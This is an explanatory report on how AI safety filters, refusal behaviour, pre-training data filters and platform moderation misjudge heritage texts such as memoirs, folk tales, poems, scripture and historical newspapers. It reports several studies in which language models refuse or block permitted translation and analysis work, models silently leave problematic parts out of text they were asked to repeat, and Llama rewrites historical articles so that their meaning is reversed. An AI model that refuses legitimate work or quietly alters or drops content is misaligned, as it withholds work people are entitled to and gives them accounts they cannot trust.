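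Tekgürler wrote a short Turkish sentence in which a young victim says, without giving any detail, that she was sexually assaulted. Gemini 1.5 Pro left it untranslated even with the adjustable filters off, which may have been due to the same limit.

The arguments for the fixed limit do not apply to this sentence. It describes no sexual act, and the people most likely to need a translation include doctors, police officers and court interpreters. A rule meant to protect children defeats its purpose if it stops a child from reporting abuse to someone who speaks another language. Tekgürler tested only one such sentence, so the result cannot show how common the problem is.

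### Did the content or the language cause the blocks?

Tekgürler ran the German test to find out whether the filter blocked passages because of the memoir's content or because of the difficulty of a low-resource language. The filter blocked 19% of the German passages and 23% of the Ottoman ones. It should have blocked far fewer German passages if Ottoman Turkish had been the main problem, so Tekgürler concludes that the content was responsible.

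Content is the best explanation for most of the blocks, because the rates are similar and the flags cluster by plot. Language could still have a smaller effect, since the two sets of passages are not directly comparable.

An Ottoman passage covers roughly twice as much of the story as a German one, which gives the filter more chances to find something objectionable. Suppose each German sentence has a 19% chance of a block. If blocks fell at random, a passage two sentences long would have a chance of

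*1 − 0.81² ≈ 34%.*

If blocked sentences always came in neighbouring pairs, the chance could stay as low as 19%. The actual Ottoman rate of 23% lies between these values, so length alone could explain the difference between the languages.

The German and Ottoman passages differed more in the categories that triggered blocks than in their overall block rates. Sexual content figured in 42% of the German blocks and 29% of the Ottoman ones, while harassment figured in 56% of the German blocks and 75% of the Ottoman ones, though Tekgürler calls the distributions broadly similar. Longer passages can trigger more categories at once, and 49% of the blocked Ottoman passages triggered at least two, compared with 37% of the German ones.

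Sexual flags were rarer in Ottoman than in German even as a share of all passages (6.6% against 8.1%), and length does not explain the difference. The German translators may have chosen franker words, or the matching software may have dropped different parts of the story. The filter may also have missed sexual language in Ottoman that it detected in German, which would be a language effect opposite to the one critics usually expect.

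The workshop sentence suggests that an unfamiliar language can cause some errors even if content causes most of them. A better comparison would use exactly the same passages in both languages and count those that the filter blocked in only one. It would also include more books, because the 23% figure comes from one memoir and one model and is no guide to Ottoman literature in general, and even less to folk tales or scripture.

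### Would current models block the memoir?

No published study appears to have repeated the experiment on a 2026 model. A repeat on Gemini with default settings would probably produce far fewer blocks, because Google now leaves the adjustable filters off. Even the older Gemini translated the workshop sentence when Tekgürler turned the filters off, although he does not report how many of the 174 passages it could translate that way.

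Developers cannot turn off Gemini's protections against harms such as child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons, according to Google's guide for app developers, which covers the recent Gemini 4 Argon. Most of the memoir's scenes of war and captivity should not fall into these categories. The model itself might still refuse some passages, and a company that builds a translation tool on Gemini can turn the adjustable filters back on. The tool's users may never learn which settings the company chose.

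Scores from an old filter are also a poor guide to a new one. Google says it does not update the adjustable filter for a released model version, but may change it for a later one. One user on Google's cloud community forum describes sending the same message, which contained obscenities and a death threat, to two versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro. The earlier version rated it high for harassment and dangerous content and blocked it. The later one rated it low for harassment and negligible for dangerous content. A single post is weak evidence, but a change that large could easily alter the results for the memoir.

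A historian could also try another translation system. Tekgürler compared 11 systems on the memoir using chrF, which measures how much the letter sequences in a translation overlap with those in the published English version. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest, at 40, and Gemini 1.5 scored 38. A conventional translation program for modern Turkish scored 19, or 24 after Tekgürler trained it further on novels and a few Ottoman works. The paper does not report how often the other systems refused or blocked passages.

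Conventional translation programs are a more practical alternative in languages they handle well. *Aligning Large Language Models to Low-Resource Languages through LLM-Based Selective Translation* (2025) notes that language models often refuse to translate unsafe text, whereas Google's conventional translation service usually translates it. The researchers therefore used Google's service to translate all the unsafe examples in their training data.

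### Tests on everyday text

*MultiSlav* (Kot, Koszowski and colleagues, 2025) compared translation systems on 997 general-purpose sentences in Czech, Polish, Slovak, Slovene and English. Translating every sentence from each language into the other four required 19,940 translations. GPT-3.5 returned 109 empty responses, PaLM 2, an older Google model, returned 23, and Google Translate returned none. The researchers checked the empty responses by hand and found that all involved subjects such as racial stereotypes, sexual content, manslaughter, drugs or explosives.

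Other researchers have reported failures when translating informal English or social media posts. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) describes 17,495 attempts to translate sentences from that dialect into standard English. A safety filter blocked ten, mostly for violent insults or sexual content that mentioned minors. *When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard* (2025) reports much higher refusal rates on some collections of posts after the researchers gave a language model detailed translation guidelines.

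| Text | System | Share blocked, refused or empty |
|---|---|---|
| Memoir, from Ottoman (Tekgürler) | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 23% |
| Memoir, from German (Tekgürler) | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 19% |
| Posts, with translation guidelines (*When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard*) | A language model | Up to 8% |
| General-purpose sentences (Kot and colleagues) | GPT-3.5 | 0.55% |
| General-purpose sentences (Kot and colleagues) | PaLM 2 | 0.12% |
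| African American English (*LLMs Silently Correct African American English*) | A language model with a safety filter | 0.06% |

The systems and settings differ, so the table cannot show how much of the gap comes from the texts. But a war memoir contains far more violence than a set of general-purpose sentences. A developer who tested a translation tool only on general-purpose sentences could conclude that blocks were negligible, and then have a fifth of a memoir blocked.

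The guidelines in the study of posts included explicit instructions to keep profanity, which the researchers think probably caused the extra refusals. Scholars might have the same problem, since they often need translations that preserve insults and obscenities. Some of the refusals, however, occurred because the posts were very short or seemed incomplete.

### When the target language matters

Kot and colleagues also found that blocking could depend on the target language, not only on the content of the source sentence. A language model translated the English sentence "When the official arrived, the apartment exploded" into Polish, but a content filter blocked the translation into Czech.

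The Czech wording might have raised the filter's score, or the result might have varied by chance, as may have happened when Tekgürler sent the Ottoman passages again. Repeating each request several times would help distinguish between these explanations.

A larger comparison suggests that such inconsistency extends beyond one sentence. In *On the Implications of Verbose LLM Outputs*, Briakou, Liu and colleagues (2024) examined how eight language models translated English text into eight languages for WMT 2024, an annual translation competition. They used Gemini 1.5 Pro to detect refusals and unrequested commentary, then checked its detections by hand and found about 90% correct. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro refused fairly consistently across languages. Mistral Large, Phi-3 Medium and Command R+ were more likely to refuse to translate a text into one language but translate it into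 another.

Besides refusing on safety grounds, models declined to translate web addresses, emojis and computer code, which accounted for many of Gemini's refusals. Claude was more sensitive to possible harm and copyright. It declined to translate one line of dialogue into German, explaining that quotations and song lyrics might be under copyright, and offered a paraphrase instead. Traditional songs could plausibly trigger the same caution, even when nobody owns the rights.

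Literary text accounted for 11% of the refusals, compared with 68% for social media, 18% for speech and 3% for news. These figures do not show how often models refused literary text, because that also depends on how many literary passages they received. The source texts were in English, so the results are not direct evidence about heritage texts in other languages.

Refusals can also distort comparisons of translation quality. Briakou and colleagues removed every source text that had led any model to refuse or add commentary, at most 13% of the texts in each language. By an automatic quality measure, Gemini 1.5 Pro then ranked in the top group for six of the eight languages, up from two. The original scores could have made Gemini look like a poor translator, when part of the problem was that it sometimes gave no translation or added comments.

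An incomplete answer may be harder to detect than a refusal. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) asked models to repeat texts and found that some left out the problematic parts, GPT-5 most often. If a model did the same while translating a memoir, the translation could still read smoothly, and anyone who could not read the original might not notice the gap.

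### Survivors' testimony in English

English texts can produce even higher refusal rates than the Ottoman memoir. In *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?*, Zhu, Stringfield and colleagues (2026) asked language models to identify themes in interviews with 21 Black men from the Washington, DC, area who had survived gun violence. The interviews are modern research data rather than heritage texts, but like Osman Agha's memoir, they are first-person accounts of violence.

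The researchers tested two small Llama models from Meta, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. In 118 experiments, they varied the prompt and how they divided the interviews. The models refused an average of 44% of requests, with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. Refusals left out as much as 65% of some men's accounts.

Zhu and colleagues searched the refusals for keywords to identify the models' stated reasons. The most common reason was the description of gun violence, which the models often called too graphic. Some refusals said the model could not discuss material that promoted or glorified violence, although the men were describing their own injuries. Many of the prompts told the model to act as an anthropologist studying survivors' experiences, but this did not prevent the refusals.

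The models almost always refused passages that contained explicit words or African American English, especially a racial slur that the men did not use as an insult. They also often refused passages about race and sexual activity, both of which were central to the original research.

The human analysts needed about 12 hours each but could work through the violent passages and understand the dialect. Larger models might refuse less often, but Zhu and colleagues had limited computing power and ran the models on university servers to protect the men's privacy. An archive with sensitive testimony might have to make the same choice.

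## Audits of literary and historical collections

An audit runs a filter over a known collection, such as a library's digitised books, and examines what the filter flags. It can cover millions of texts, far more than a translation experiment, and it shows which works a pre-training filter would keep out of a model's training data. It does not show what users encounter, because a model may know a ballad from a copy the filter missed, and a user can paste in a poem the model never saw in training.

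Researchers who audit a filter usually read only the flagged texts, and often only those with the highest scores. They can estimate the filter's precision this way, but not its false positive rate.

### What C4's word list removed

The best-studied word list is the one used to clean C4, an English web collection. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* compares C4 with a version built the same way but without the list.

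| | Pages | Tokens (words or pieces of words) |
|---|---|---|
| Without the word list | 395 million | 198 billion |
| With the word list | 365 million | 156 billion |
| Removed by the list | 30 million (8%) | 42 billion (21%) |

By these figures, the average removed page had about 1,400 tokens and the average kept page about 430. Length probably explains part of the gap, as it may have for the Ottoman passages. This is a problem for books, because if a website put a whole epic on one page, a single listed word would cause the filter to remove all of it.

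The researchers used software to sort a random sample of 100,000 removed pages into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others dealt with science, medicine, law or politics. The list clearly removed much more than pornography, though not all of the remaining 69% were false positives, since a page about politics can also contain abuse.

The word list also removed 42% of the pages that software classified as African American English and 32% of those in English associated with Hispanic Americans, compared with 6.2% of those in English associated with white Americans. Collectors often write down songs and tales in dialect, so a word list could affect these texts in the same way. But the study had no category for literature, and all the pages were in English. The paper recommends against using word lists to filter web collections.

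Such lists also produce false positives on old texts. *Toxicity of the Commons* reports that "bitch" was common in one set of historical newspapers, where it always meant a female dog or other animal.

Some of C4's other rules would damage verse even though they don't screen for harm. In *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019) kept only lines ending in a full stop, an exclamation mark, a question mark or a closing quotation mark. The first line of the wedding couplet ends in a comma, so this rule would delete it and keep the second. They also dropped pages with fewer than five sentences, which would exclude many short poems and proverbs. An audit of the word list alone would miss these losses.

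### Seven filters compared

Other filters remove different material. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) ran seven of them on five samples of English web pages from August 2024, each containing about 103,000 pages. They counted how many mentions of named people each filter removed, dividing the people into four groups by gender and by Western or post-colonial origin.

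C4's word list removed between 1.6% and 4.2% of the mentions, depending on the group. A second list, drawn from a database of hate speech terms, and three toxicity classifiers each removed less than 1%. These figures probably understate the effect of C4's list, because Stranisci and Hardmeier removed single sentences, while C4's makers removed whole pages.

The filters also differed in what they flagged as harmful. One classifier flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that another flagged. Both word lists and all three classifiers removed mentions of women at higher rates than mentions of men from the same group, except in one case where the rates were equal. Among Western women, the filters removed mentions of pornographic actors most often, so some of this difference reflects the sexual content that the filters target.

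The most frequent matches on the hate speech list included "slave" and "married to". Neither is hateful in itself, and both are common in folk tales, scripture and captivity memoirs. C4's list most often matched words such as "sex" and "ass", which means "donkey" in older English Bibles and fables. Stranisci and Hardmeier did not test such works.

The remaining two filters screened for quality instead of harm, removing pages that differed too much from a set of approved texts. The one trained on Wikipedia removed 11% to 17% of the mentions, and the one trained on web pages popular with Reddit users removed 33% to 45%. They were poor safety filters, since they kept about 90% and 69%, respectively, of the sentences that the other filters had flagged. But they could threaten heritage texts more than any toxicity filter, because a ballad or a prayer is not much like an encyclopedia article.

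Outsiders can rarely repeat such tests on the filters companies now use. Stranisci and Hardmeier reviewed 55 technical reports on language models and found that most recent ones do not disclose the filtering code or its results.

### A modern classifier on old texts

*Toxicity of the Commons* deals with material much closer to heritage texts. Its authors needed a filter for Common Corpus, a collection of about two trillion tokens of uncopyrighted or openly licensed text. *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) describes the cultural part of the collection as books and periodicals, many from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries.

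The high scores described earlier came from a ready-made classifier, trained on modern web text, that rates toxicity from 0 to 1. The team printed several of the passages:

- An English Bible passage, from Deuteronomy, scored 0.99. It forbids eating animals that have died naturally, bans cooking a young goat in its mother's milk and tells people to set aside a tenth of their corn, wine and oil.
- A French passage scored 0.97. It quotes the inscription on a church bell from 1753, mostly in capital letters and with some characters garbled by scanning.
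- A newspaper page combined advice on managing workers, an advertisement for baking powder and a report on the census. The researchers blame the phrase "fear, hate and strike" and the word "army", which the reporter used to convey the number of census takers.
- A newspaper report of a man who cut his mother's throat scored 0.99.

The flags on the bell inscription and the census report are clear errors. The Bible passage contains no insult or threat, and the researchers suspect its archaic language triggered the flag. The murder report differs because it describes real, graphic violence. The researchers argue that a filter should keep such texts because they do not promote violence, but someone with a stricter rule could defend the flag.

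At any plausible threshold, a pre-training filter would have removed all three passages with printed scores. Other Bible passages also scored high, but the study does not report how many, or what share of all high scores were wrong. The examples prove that the classifier made serious errors on harmless old texts, but not how often. The biblical example is in English, so it is little evidence of how the classifier would treat scripture in other languages.

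### Celadon, a classifier for old texts

The team then built its own classifier, Celadon, for nine languages: English, French, German, Italian, Spanish, Polish, Portuguese, Dutch and Latin. Celadon scores a passage from 0 to 3 on each of five dimensions: race and origin, gender and sexuality, religion, ability, and violence. A passage that scores 0 may mention stereotypes or violence, but does so objectively. A score of 3 is for open hatred, calls for violence or persuasive stereotyping.

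The researchers could not label enough old text by hand, so they used Meta's Llama 3.1 to score 2 million passages. They had also tried Claude 3 Haiku, which was the most likely of three models to refuse the task. They then trained a classifier, Celadon, on about 641,000 of Llama's labels, leaving out many harmless passages so that these would not dominate the training data. Celadon is over 40 times faster than Llama, which matters for a collection of this size.

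To check Llama's scores, people labelled only 15 passages, all from old US newspapers. The human score for bias about origin in a report about drunken Native Americans is 0 in one place in the study and 2 in another. The explanations for three other passages refer to an outdated word for Chinese people that does not appear in those passages. Llama gave the report about Native Americans 3 for race and 2 for violence, while the human score was 0 for both. The researchers nevertheless judged Llama well aligned with the human labels overall.

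They tested Celadon on about 133,000 further passages labelled by Llama. The last two columns below follow from the study's full counts.

| Dimension | Same score as Llama | Llama gave 0, Celadon gave 1 or more | Llama gave 3, Celadon gave 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race and origin | 95.1% | 2.3% | 21% |
| Gender and sexuality | 95.5% | 2.3% | 11% |
| Religion | 93.1% | 3.9% | 12% |
| Ability | 98.5% | 0.7% | 24% |
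| Violence | 79.9% | 15.6% | 4% |

The third column shows the share of Llama's scores of 0 that Celadon raised, and the fourth shows the share of Llama's scores of 3 that Celadon lowered to 0.

The researchers point out that the high agreement in the second column is misleading. A program that scored every passage 0 for ability would have matched Llama 98.0% of the time. When the researchers adjusted for the rarity of high scores, accuracy fell to 70–75% on every dimension.

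Violence is the dimension most likely to affect epics and war memoirs. Celadon gave a violence score above 0 to nearly one in six passages that Llama labeled free of violence, although 83% of these scored only 1. Llama was also very sensitive to any description of violent events. Its instructions defined violence to include text that "uncritically describes" it, which would cover many heroic poems even if the model applied the definition perfectly.

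None of these figures measures agreement with human readers. If Llama misjudged a Latin hymn and Celadon learned to repeat the mistake, the test would count the result as correct. No human labels exist for any of the eight languages other than English.

The rules for using the scores are more lenient than the scores themselves. The team leaves a passage alone if its scores total 3 or less and none of them is a 3. It adds a content warning if the total is 4 to 6, or if one score is 3 and the rest are 0. It considers a passage toxic enough to rewrite only if the total is 7 or more. Each dimension has a maximum score of 3, so reaching 7 requires scoring on at least three dimensions. A battle poem with no other objectionable content could get a warning but would never qualify for rewriting, though a sectarian epic that also insulted women might.

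Llama generates the warnings and can classify a text as needing none. One printed example is an old Italian fable about a man who finds a youth stealing his apples. He tries kind words, then throws herbs, and finally drives the thief away with stones. The moral is that a wise person tries everything else before resorting to force. Llama correctly classified the fable as harmless. Direct results on traditional tales in languages other than English are rare, but this is a single example that the researchers selected.

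### Rewriting the worst passages

For passages that reach the highest level, the team prompts Llama to remove the toxic content and otherwise stay close to the original. If Llama classifies the passage as harmless, it returns the text unchanged. *Detoxifying the Commons*, the team's summary of the project, reports that about 1% of the data received this treatment.

The researchers did not want to delete these passages because old texts free of copyright are scarce and earlier filters had removed text by and about marginalised groups. They also wanted to preserve the collection's historical character, and warned that too much correction would be almost as harmful as too little.

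The printed examples show how badly rewriting can distort a text. One is a newspaper article about Langston, a Black politician seeking a seat in Congress. The writer uses a slur and remarks that the government has become good at "disposing of" Black politicians in a way that pleases white Republicans. In Llama's rewrite, the government has become good at "addressing the concerns of African American leaders", which is nearly the opposite. Llama also changed an accusation that a rival's supporters "stole votes" to one that they "mishandled" them.

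Another article describes how work in the American South was divided by race, and criticises "lazy whites" who lived off the labour of Black people. Llama replaced "whites" with "wealthy landowners" or "landowners" and "blacks" with "laborers". The rewritten version no longer mentions race, which was the article's subject, and adds a claim about land ownership that the original writer did not make.

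Neither article should have qualified for rewriting based on its human scores. The first had a single 3, enough for a warning, and the second had a single 2, which calls for no action. The researchers may have chosen them only to illustrate the method, or Llama may have scored them higher.

A model trained on a rewritten copy of a historical newspaper could learn a false account of the past, and its users would have no way to tell, even though the library still has the original. A content warning avoids this danger because it leaves the words intact. *Detoxifying the Commons* leaves to future work whether either treatment makes a model less harmful, so the benefit that might justify the distortion was unproven when the team released its tools.

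Software can also alter an old text by accident. One violent passage in the study is an oath attributed to the Jesuits. Partway through, the printed text changes to "I can't fulfill that request", followed by a description of the oath and an offer of other help. The team had used a language model to correct scanning errors, and the model probably inserted this refusal.

Langlais and colleagues do not say how many works in Common Corpus the toxicity step removed, labelled or rewrote. The cultural part also includes languages that Celadon was not trained on, such as Danish, Serbian and Greek, and small amounts of Arabic, Bengali, Persian, Sanskrit and Urdu. The study of Celadon gives no error rates for these languages.

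### Older and newer children's stories

In *Trustworthiness of Children Stories Generated by Large Language Models*, Bhandari and Brennan (2023) compared 122 older English-language stories, mainly folk tales and fairy tales, with 10 published after 2000. They scored every sentence with Detoxify, a classifier that rates toxicity, severe toxicity, obscenity, threats, insults and hatred of identity groups. The older stories scored higher on all six measures.

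Bhandari and Brennan conclude that writers have become more careful about the language they use for children. That may well be true, since many old tales include threats and cruel punishments. But Detoxify could also have misclassified old-fashioned wording, and the researchers do not report checking the flagged sentences by hand. They compared percentages to adjust for the different numbers of stories, but ten stories are too few to represent modern children's literature. The absence of modern sentences flagged for identity hatred, for instance, could easily be chance.

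The study also supports some filtering. When the researchers asked two language models to continue the openings of old stories, the continuations had toxicity scores similar to those of the old stories, and longer openings led to higher scores. A company building a storytelling model for young children might reasonably leave some old tales out of its training data, though this would make little sense for a model meant to help folklorists.

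### Labels instead of deletion

*Institutional Books* (Lowry-Duda, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2026) describes 983,004 digitised volumes in about 250 languages from Harvard's library data project. Developers had started to train models on the collection, and the team saw a conflict between the developers' usual methods and careful stewardship. Developers who clean web data often keep only English, which would discard half of this collection. They also delete repeated passages, which breaks up books, and remove footnotes and tables of contents.

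The Harvard team prefers to mark such material and leave it in place. Its software identifies the language of each paragraph, groups paragraphs that appear more than once and separates the main text from material such as indexes. Users can then decide what to exclude. The software removes page numbers, running headers and pages scanned twice, but the team keeps the unmodified text from the scans available.

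The team's labels do not cover toxicity, so the project offers no evidence about false positives. Its method could still limit the harm from false positives. If a classifier wrongly gave a Bible passage a toxicity score of 0.99, the score would remain as a label beside the passage, and a later user could ignore or replace it. This would help only if developers did not delete everything above a threshold.

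*Wieszcz-XIX* describes a historical Polish collection whose makers record each text they reject and the filter settings that caused the rejection. If they loosen a setting, they can reconsider the works that the stricter one excluded. They also exempt Wolne Lektury, an online library of Polish literature, from the automatic checks they apply to less reliable sources. Those checks concern text quality, such as whether enough of the characters are letters, but the same kind of record would make a toxicity filter much easier to audit.

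### No audit in a minority language

No published audit appears to have tested a safety filter on folk songs, folk tales or scripture in a minority language. The closest evidence comes from old books and newspapers in major European languages and Latin, and people checked the labels only in English.

Researchers could use the Harvard collection for such an audit because its labels let them find every paragraph in a given language. Of its roughly 250 languages, 168 have fewer than 30 volumes each. That is too little text to train a good classifier, but with so few books, a speaker of the language could check a large share of what a filter flags.

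## Removals on social platforms and what speakers report

Social platforms also sometimes take down poems, prayers and traditional art that people post. The best public records of such removals come from the Oversight Board, a body that Meta created to review moderation on Facebook and Instagram. Users can take a case to the Board after Meta rejects their appeal. Meta must follow the Board's rulings on individual posts but can decline its recommendations about rules.

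For a full decision, the Board asks Meta how the removal happened and publishes much of the answer. In other cases, Meta restores the post as soon as the Board raises it, and the Board publishes only a short summary. The Board does not always say in these summaries whether software or a person made the mistake.

### Violent words in a belt and a poem

In August 2021, an Indigenous artist in North America posted a picture of a wampum belt on Facebook. These belts are woven with shells to form images that record stories and agreements. This one was a response to the discovery of unmarked graves at a former residential school for Indigenous children in Kamloops, Canada. It was titled "Kill the Indian/ Save the Man", a phrase from Richard Henry Pratt, the army officer who founded the first federal boarding school for Native children in the United States. The artist explained the images and wrote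 that the "sole purpose is to bring awareness to this horrific story".

According to the Oversight Board's *Wampum belt*, two classifiers flagged an artist's post. The first analysed the content and gave it a low confidence score for hate speech. The second predicted from other signals that many people would see it. Because hate speech does more harm when it spreads widely, Meta's system sent the post to a human reviewer, who removed it. A second reviewer rejected the artist's appeal. No user had complained about the post.

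The software sent the post for human review, which is a sensible way to handle uncertain cases, but both reviewers mistook a quotation for an attack. Meta could not explain why, since its reviewers do not record their reasons. Under their instructions, they had to remove hate speech when the user's intent was unclear. As far as the Board knew, they had no guidance on art that quotes hateful words.

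Both reviewers worked in the Asia-Pacific region, far from where the history behind the belt took place. Meta argued that they did not need to know that history because the post's purpose was stated in the post itself. The Board recommended that Meta test how accurately reviewers judge art and posts about human rights abuses, and whether their location makes a difference. It also thought that the quotation marks around the title should have made a reviewer look more closely. Quotation marks do not reliably prevent mistakes by software either. GPT-4 wrongly flagged replies to misinformation more often when they contained quotation marks.

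The Oversight Board's *Russian poem* (2022) describes a removal in which software apparently played no part. A Facebook user in Latvia posted a photograph of a body in a street in Bucha, Ukraine, with a Russian text that compared the Russian army to the Nazis. The post ended with lines from the Soviet poet Konstantin Simonov's Second World War poem "Kill him!", including "kill the fascist". Another user reported the post as violent and graphic. A human reviewer removed it as hate speech, and a second reviewer upheld the removal.

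This case is harder than the wampum belt case because the Latvian user quoted a call to kill during a war, when some readers might act on it. The artist had quoted Pratt's phrase to condemn it. The Board concluded that the lines described a state of mind and served as a warning that Ukrainians might take revenge. Meta eventually agreed that the user was warning that history might repeat itself, and added that its rules allow calls for violence against Nazis.

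The same lines from Simonov's poem could be dangerous if an army commander posted them before a battle, despite their age and literary merit. In an earlier case from Ethiopia, the Board supported removing a post in which a regional government ministry called for the killing of soldiers who did not surrender. A filter that recognised the poem would still have to account for who was quoting it and why.

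### A word, a name and a phrase

Three shorter decisions concern poems or religious language that Meta appears to have misunderstood. None states whether software or a person made the error.

The Oversight Board's *Political Korean Poem* concerns a modern poem, "The Scream of General Hong Beom-Do" by Lee Dong Soon. The poem imagines how the general, who fought Japanese rule in the early twentieth century, would feel about a plan to move his bust from a military academy. In September 2023, a Facebook user posted an image of the poem, which contains the word *wae-nom*. Koreans historically used the word for Japanese invaders, but it has since become an insult to Japanese people. Meta removed the post for cursing at a protected group, then accepted that the poem used the word to describe invading soldiers.

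The error resembles the one over the Ottoman word for "workshop", since both words changed meaning over time. But the Korean case is less clear-cut because the older sense of *wae-nom* was also hostile, so a reviewer who knew both senses could still hesitate. Meta had also removed the poet's own post, which led other users to share the poem more widely.

In January 2023, another Facebook user marked the anniversary of Amílcar Cabral's assassination with a poem in French that they said dated from 1973. Cabral led the movement against Portuguese rule in Guinea-Bissau and Cabo Verde. Meta removed the poem under its policy against praising people and organisations it lists as dangerous. Cabral was not on the list, but Meta told the Board that someone might confuse him with a person who was. The reference to his assassination in 1973 should have prevented the mistake.

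Meta then changed its enforcement to stop similar removals of posts praising Cabral, according to the Oversight Board's *Anti-colonial leader Amílcar Cabral*. The change came only after a user had appealed to the Board. The hero of a ballad could also share a name with a listed person, and Meta might not discover the problem until someone complained.

In the third case, from June 2023, an Instagram user in Pakistan posted a photograph taken at a traditional pre-wedding event. The user was wearing bridal clothes, and the caption was "alhamdulillah", an everyday religious phrase meaning "praise be to God". Meta removed the post under the same policy on dangerous people and organisations, then admitted that the post did not refer to any of them.

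In the Oversight Board's *Praise be to God* case, the user suspected that the phrase had caused the removal. A classifier that had learned to connect Muslim expressions with terrorism could make such a mistake, as one specialist described with "Allahu Akbar". But a reviewer might have made an error, or software might have misread the photograph. The Board's decision does not establish the cause.

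### The ban on "shaheed"

Meta's treatment of the Arabic word *shaheed* affected far more posts. English speakers usually translate it as "martyr", but people also use it for someone who died in an accident, in a natural disaster or while serving their country. In some Muslim communities it is a first name or surname, and many other languages have borrowed it.

Until 2024, Meta removed every post that used the word "shaheed" for someone on its list of dangerous people, which draws partly on US government lists. Its usual exceptions for reporting, neutral discussion and condemnation did not apply, and a removal counted as a severe strike against the user's account. The Oversight Board's *Referring to Designated Dangerous Individuals as “Shaheed”* (2024) gives Meta's estimate that the word probably led to more removals than any other word or phrase on its platforms.

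Many removals do not necessarily mean many errors, because extremists sometimes use the word to glorify people who died while committing attacks. But Meta accepted that it had also removed posts that praised nobody and posed no risk. It chose a blanket ban because it found writers' intentions hard to judge across so many posts. The rule itself was at fault, since software and reviewers could apply it perfectly and still remove a historian's neutral account of a listed person's death.

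The ban covered only listed people, so an elegy that called a medieval warrior *shaheed* would not have broken it. The elegy could still have been removed if software or a reviewer mistook the warrior for someone on the list, as may have happened with Cabral.

The Board proposed that Meta remove such a use of the word only if the post breaks another rule or contains at least one of three signals of violence:

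- a picture of a weapon
- a statement that the user intends to use or carry a weapon, or that others should
- a reference to an event that Meta has designated as violent, such as a terrorist attack

Even then, the exceptions for reporting, neutral discussion and condemnation would apply. These signals are crude, because a respectful obituary could include a photograph of a soldier with a rifle. But reviewers can spot a rifle more consistently than they can work out what a stranger meant by a word with several meanings.

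Meta agreed to end the blanket ban. The Oversight Board reported that Meta would carry out five of the Board's seven recommendations in full and two in part. The partial commitments concern how Meta chooses whom to list and how it checks the accuracy of its enforcement. The Board had asked for test results on Meta's classifiers that were comparable across languages, which would help outsiders see where false positives are most common.

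### Ceremonies and nudity rules

Nudity rules can affect recordings of traditional songs and dances even when nobody objects to the words. The Mail & Guardian's *‘Hey Google, our breasts aren’t sexual’* (2017) reported that YouTube had age-restricted more than 50 videos from TV Yabantu, an online channel devoted to African culture. The videos showed bare-breasted women in traditional settings. YouTube also labelled them unsuitable for most advertisers, and the channel lost viewers and revenue. YouTube took no action on some similar videos.

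The removals affected events such as the annual reed dance in Swaziland, now Eswatini, in which about 40,000 girls and young women take part. A student from near Pietermaritzburg, South Africa, told the newspaper that about half the girls in her circle had lost images of the dance. Lazi Dlamini, the head of TV Yabantu, organised a protest in Durban, where women held placards with slogans such as "My breasts are not inappropriate".

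Google lifted the restrictions and told the Mail & Guardian that its policy did not restrict nudity that was culturally or traditionally appropriate. According to the BBC's *YouTube lifts Swazi bare-breasted dancer restrictions*, YouTube also apologised and called the restrictions an error, so by the company's own account they were false positives. Neither report establishes whether software caused them. The BBC noted that YouTube mostly relied on users to flag videos at the time, which might explain the uneven treatment, but a classifier could also have caused it if the videos scored close to its threshold.

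Meta's rules are stricter. The Oversight Board's *Images of Partially Nude Indigenous Women* (2025) covers two Instagram posts from July 2024 that showed Himba people of Namibia, whose women may traditionally go bare-chested. A nudity classifier automatically removed a photograph of two Himba women, and a human reviewer upheld the removal on appeal. The same classifier flagged a video of a Himba dance, but nobody reviewed it at first. When the video attracted more attention, the classifier flagged it again and a reviewer removed it.

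Both posts broke Meta's written rule, which forbids visible female nipples. The rule has public exceptions for breastfeeding, protest and several other contexts, but none for traditional dress, so the classifier applied the policy as written, and the dispute is about the policy. If YouTube's software had flagged the same photograph in 2017, it would have been a false positive under YouTube's policy.

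Meta's policy staff can allow cultural nudity under confidential guidelines, but ordinary reviewers cannot, and Meta does not instruct them to refer suitable posts to the policy staff. In the four cases the Board considered, Meta allowed only the posts by a Brazilian political party and a German newspaper. Both had accounts that qualified for extra review, unlike the people who shared the Himba posts.

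Meta worried that the Himba women had not agreed to have their images published. The concern is serious, but the Board found enough signs of consent in both posts. A general exception for Indigenous nudity could also protect careless or exploitative uses. The newspaper, for example, had illustrated an article about Maya parenting with a picture of a woman who appeared to belong to the Karo people of Ethiopia. A majority of the Board decided that Meta should remove that post.

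The Board recommended a public exception, applied by specialist staff, for nudity that reflects accepted custom and does not misrepresent it. In August 2025, Meta wrote in *Posts Containing Images of Partially Nude Indigenous Women* (2025) that it was still "assessing feasibility".

### Enforcement since January 2025

On January 7, 2025, Meta updated its hate speech rules, now called the Hateful Conduct policy. The update clarified that users may quote slurs to condemn them, or reclaim them for themselves, only when their intent is clear. This could be a problem for anyone who posts an old song or story without commentary, because the text alone may not show why they shared it. Even an explanation may not be enough, as it wasn't for the wampum artist.

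Later that month, an Instagram user in Argentina posted a poem across eight images. The poem criticised the government and urged indifferent readers to join a protest. The second image contained two slurs, one for gay men and one for trans women, in a passage about people who think politics does not affect them. Meta's automated systems flagged that image and sent it to a reviewer, who removed it and gave the user a strike, and a second reviewer agreed.

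The reviewers could see only the flagged image. The Oversight Board's *Poem About Political Protest in Argentina* calls it "virtually impossible" to judge the slurs correctly without the rest of the poem. Meta left the other seven images online, including one that repeated a slur, so readers saw the poem with one part missing. The same could happen to a folk tale posted as several images if a villain's insult appeared in one and the punishment in another.

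Meta restored the missing image after the Board took the case. The Board recommended that reviewers see an entire post before deciding on any part of it, and acknowledged that this would take longer. Meta told the Board that reviewers should not guess at a user's intent, but may consider it when it is obvious from the content. Poets often leave readers to infer their intent, so this instruction disadvantages poetry even when a reviewer has the whole text.

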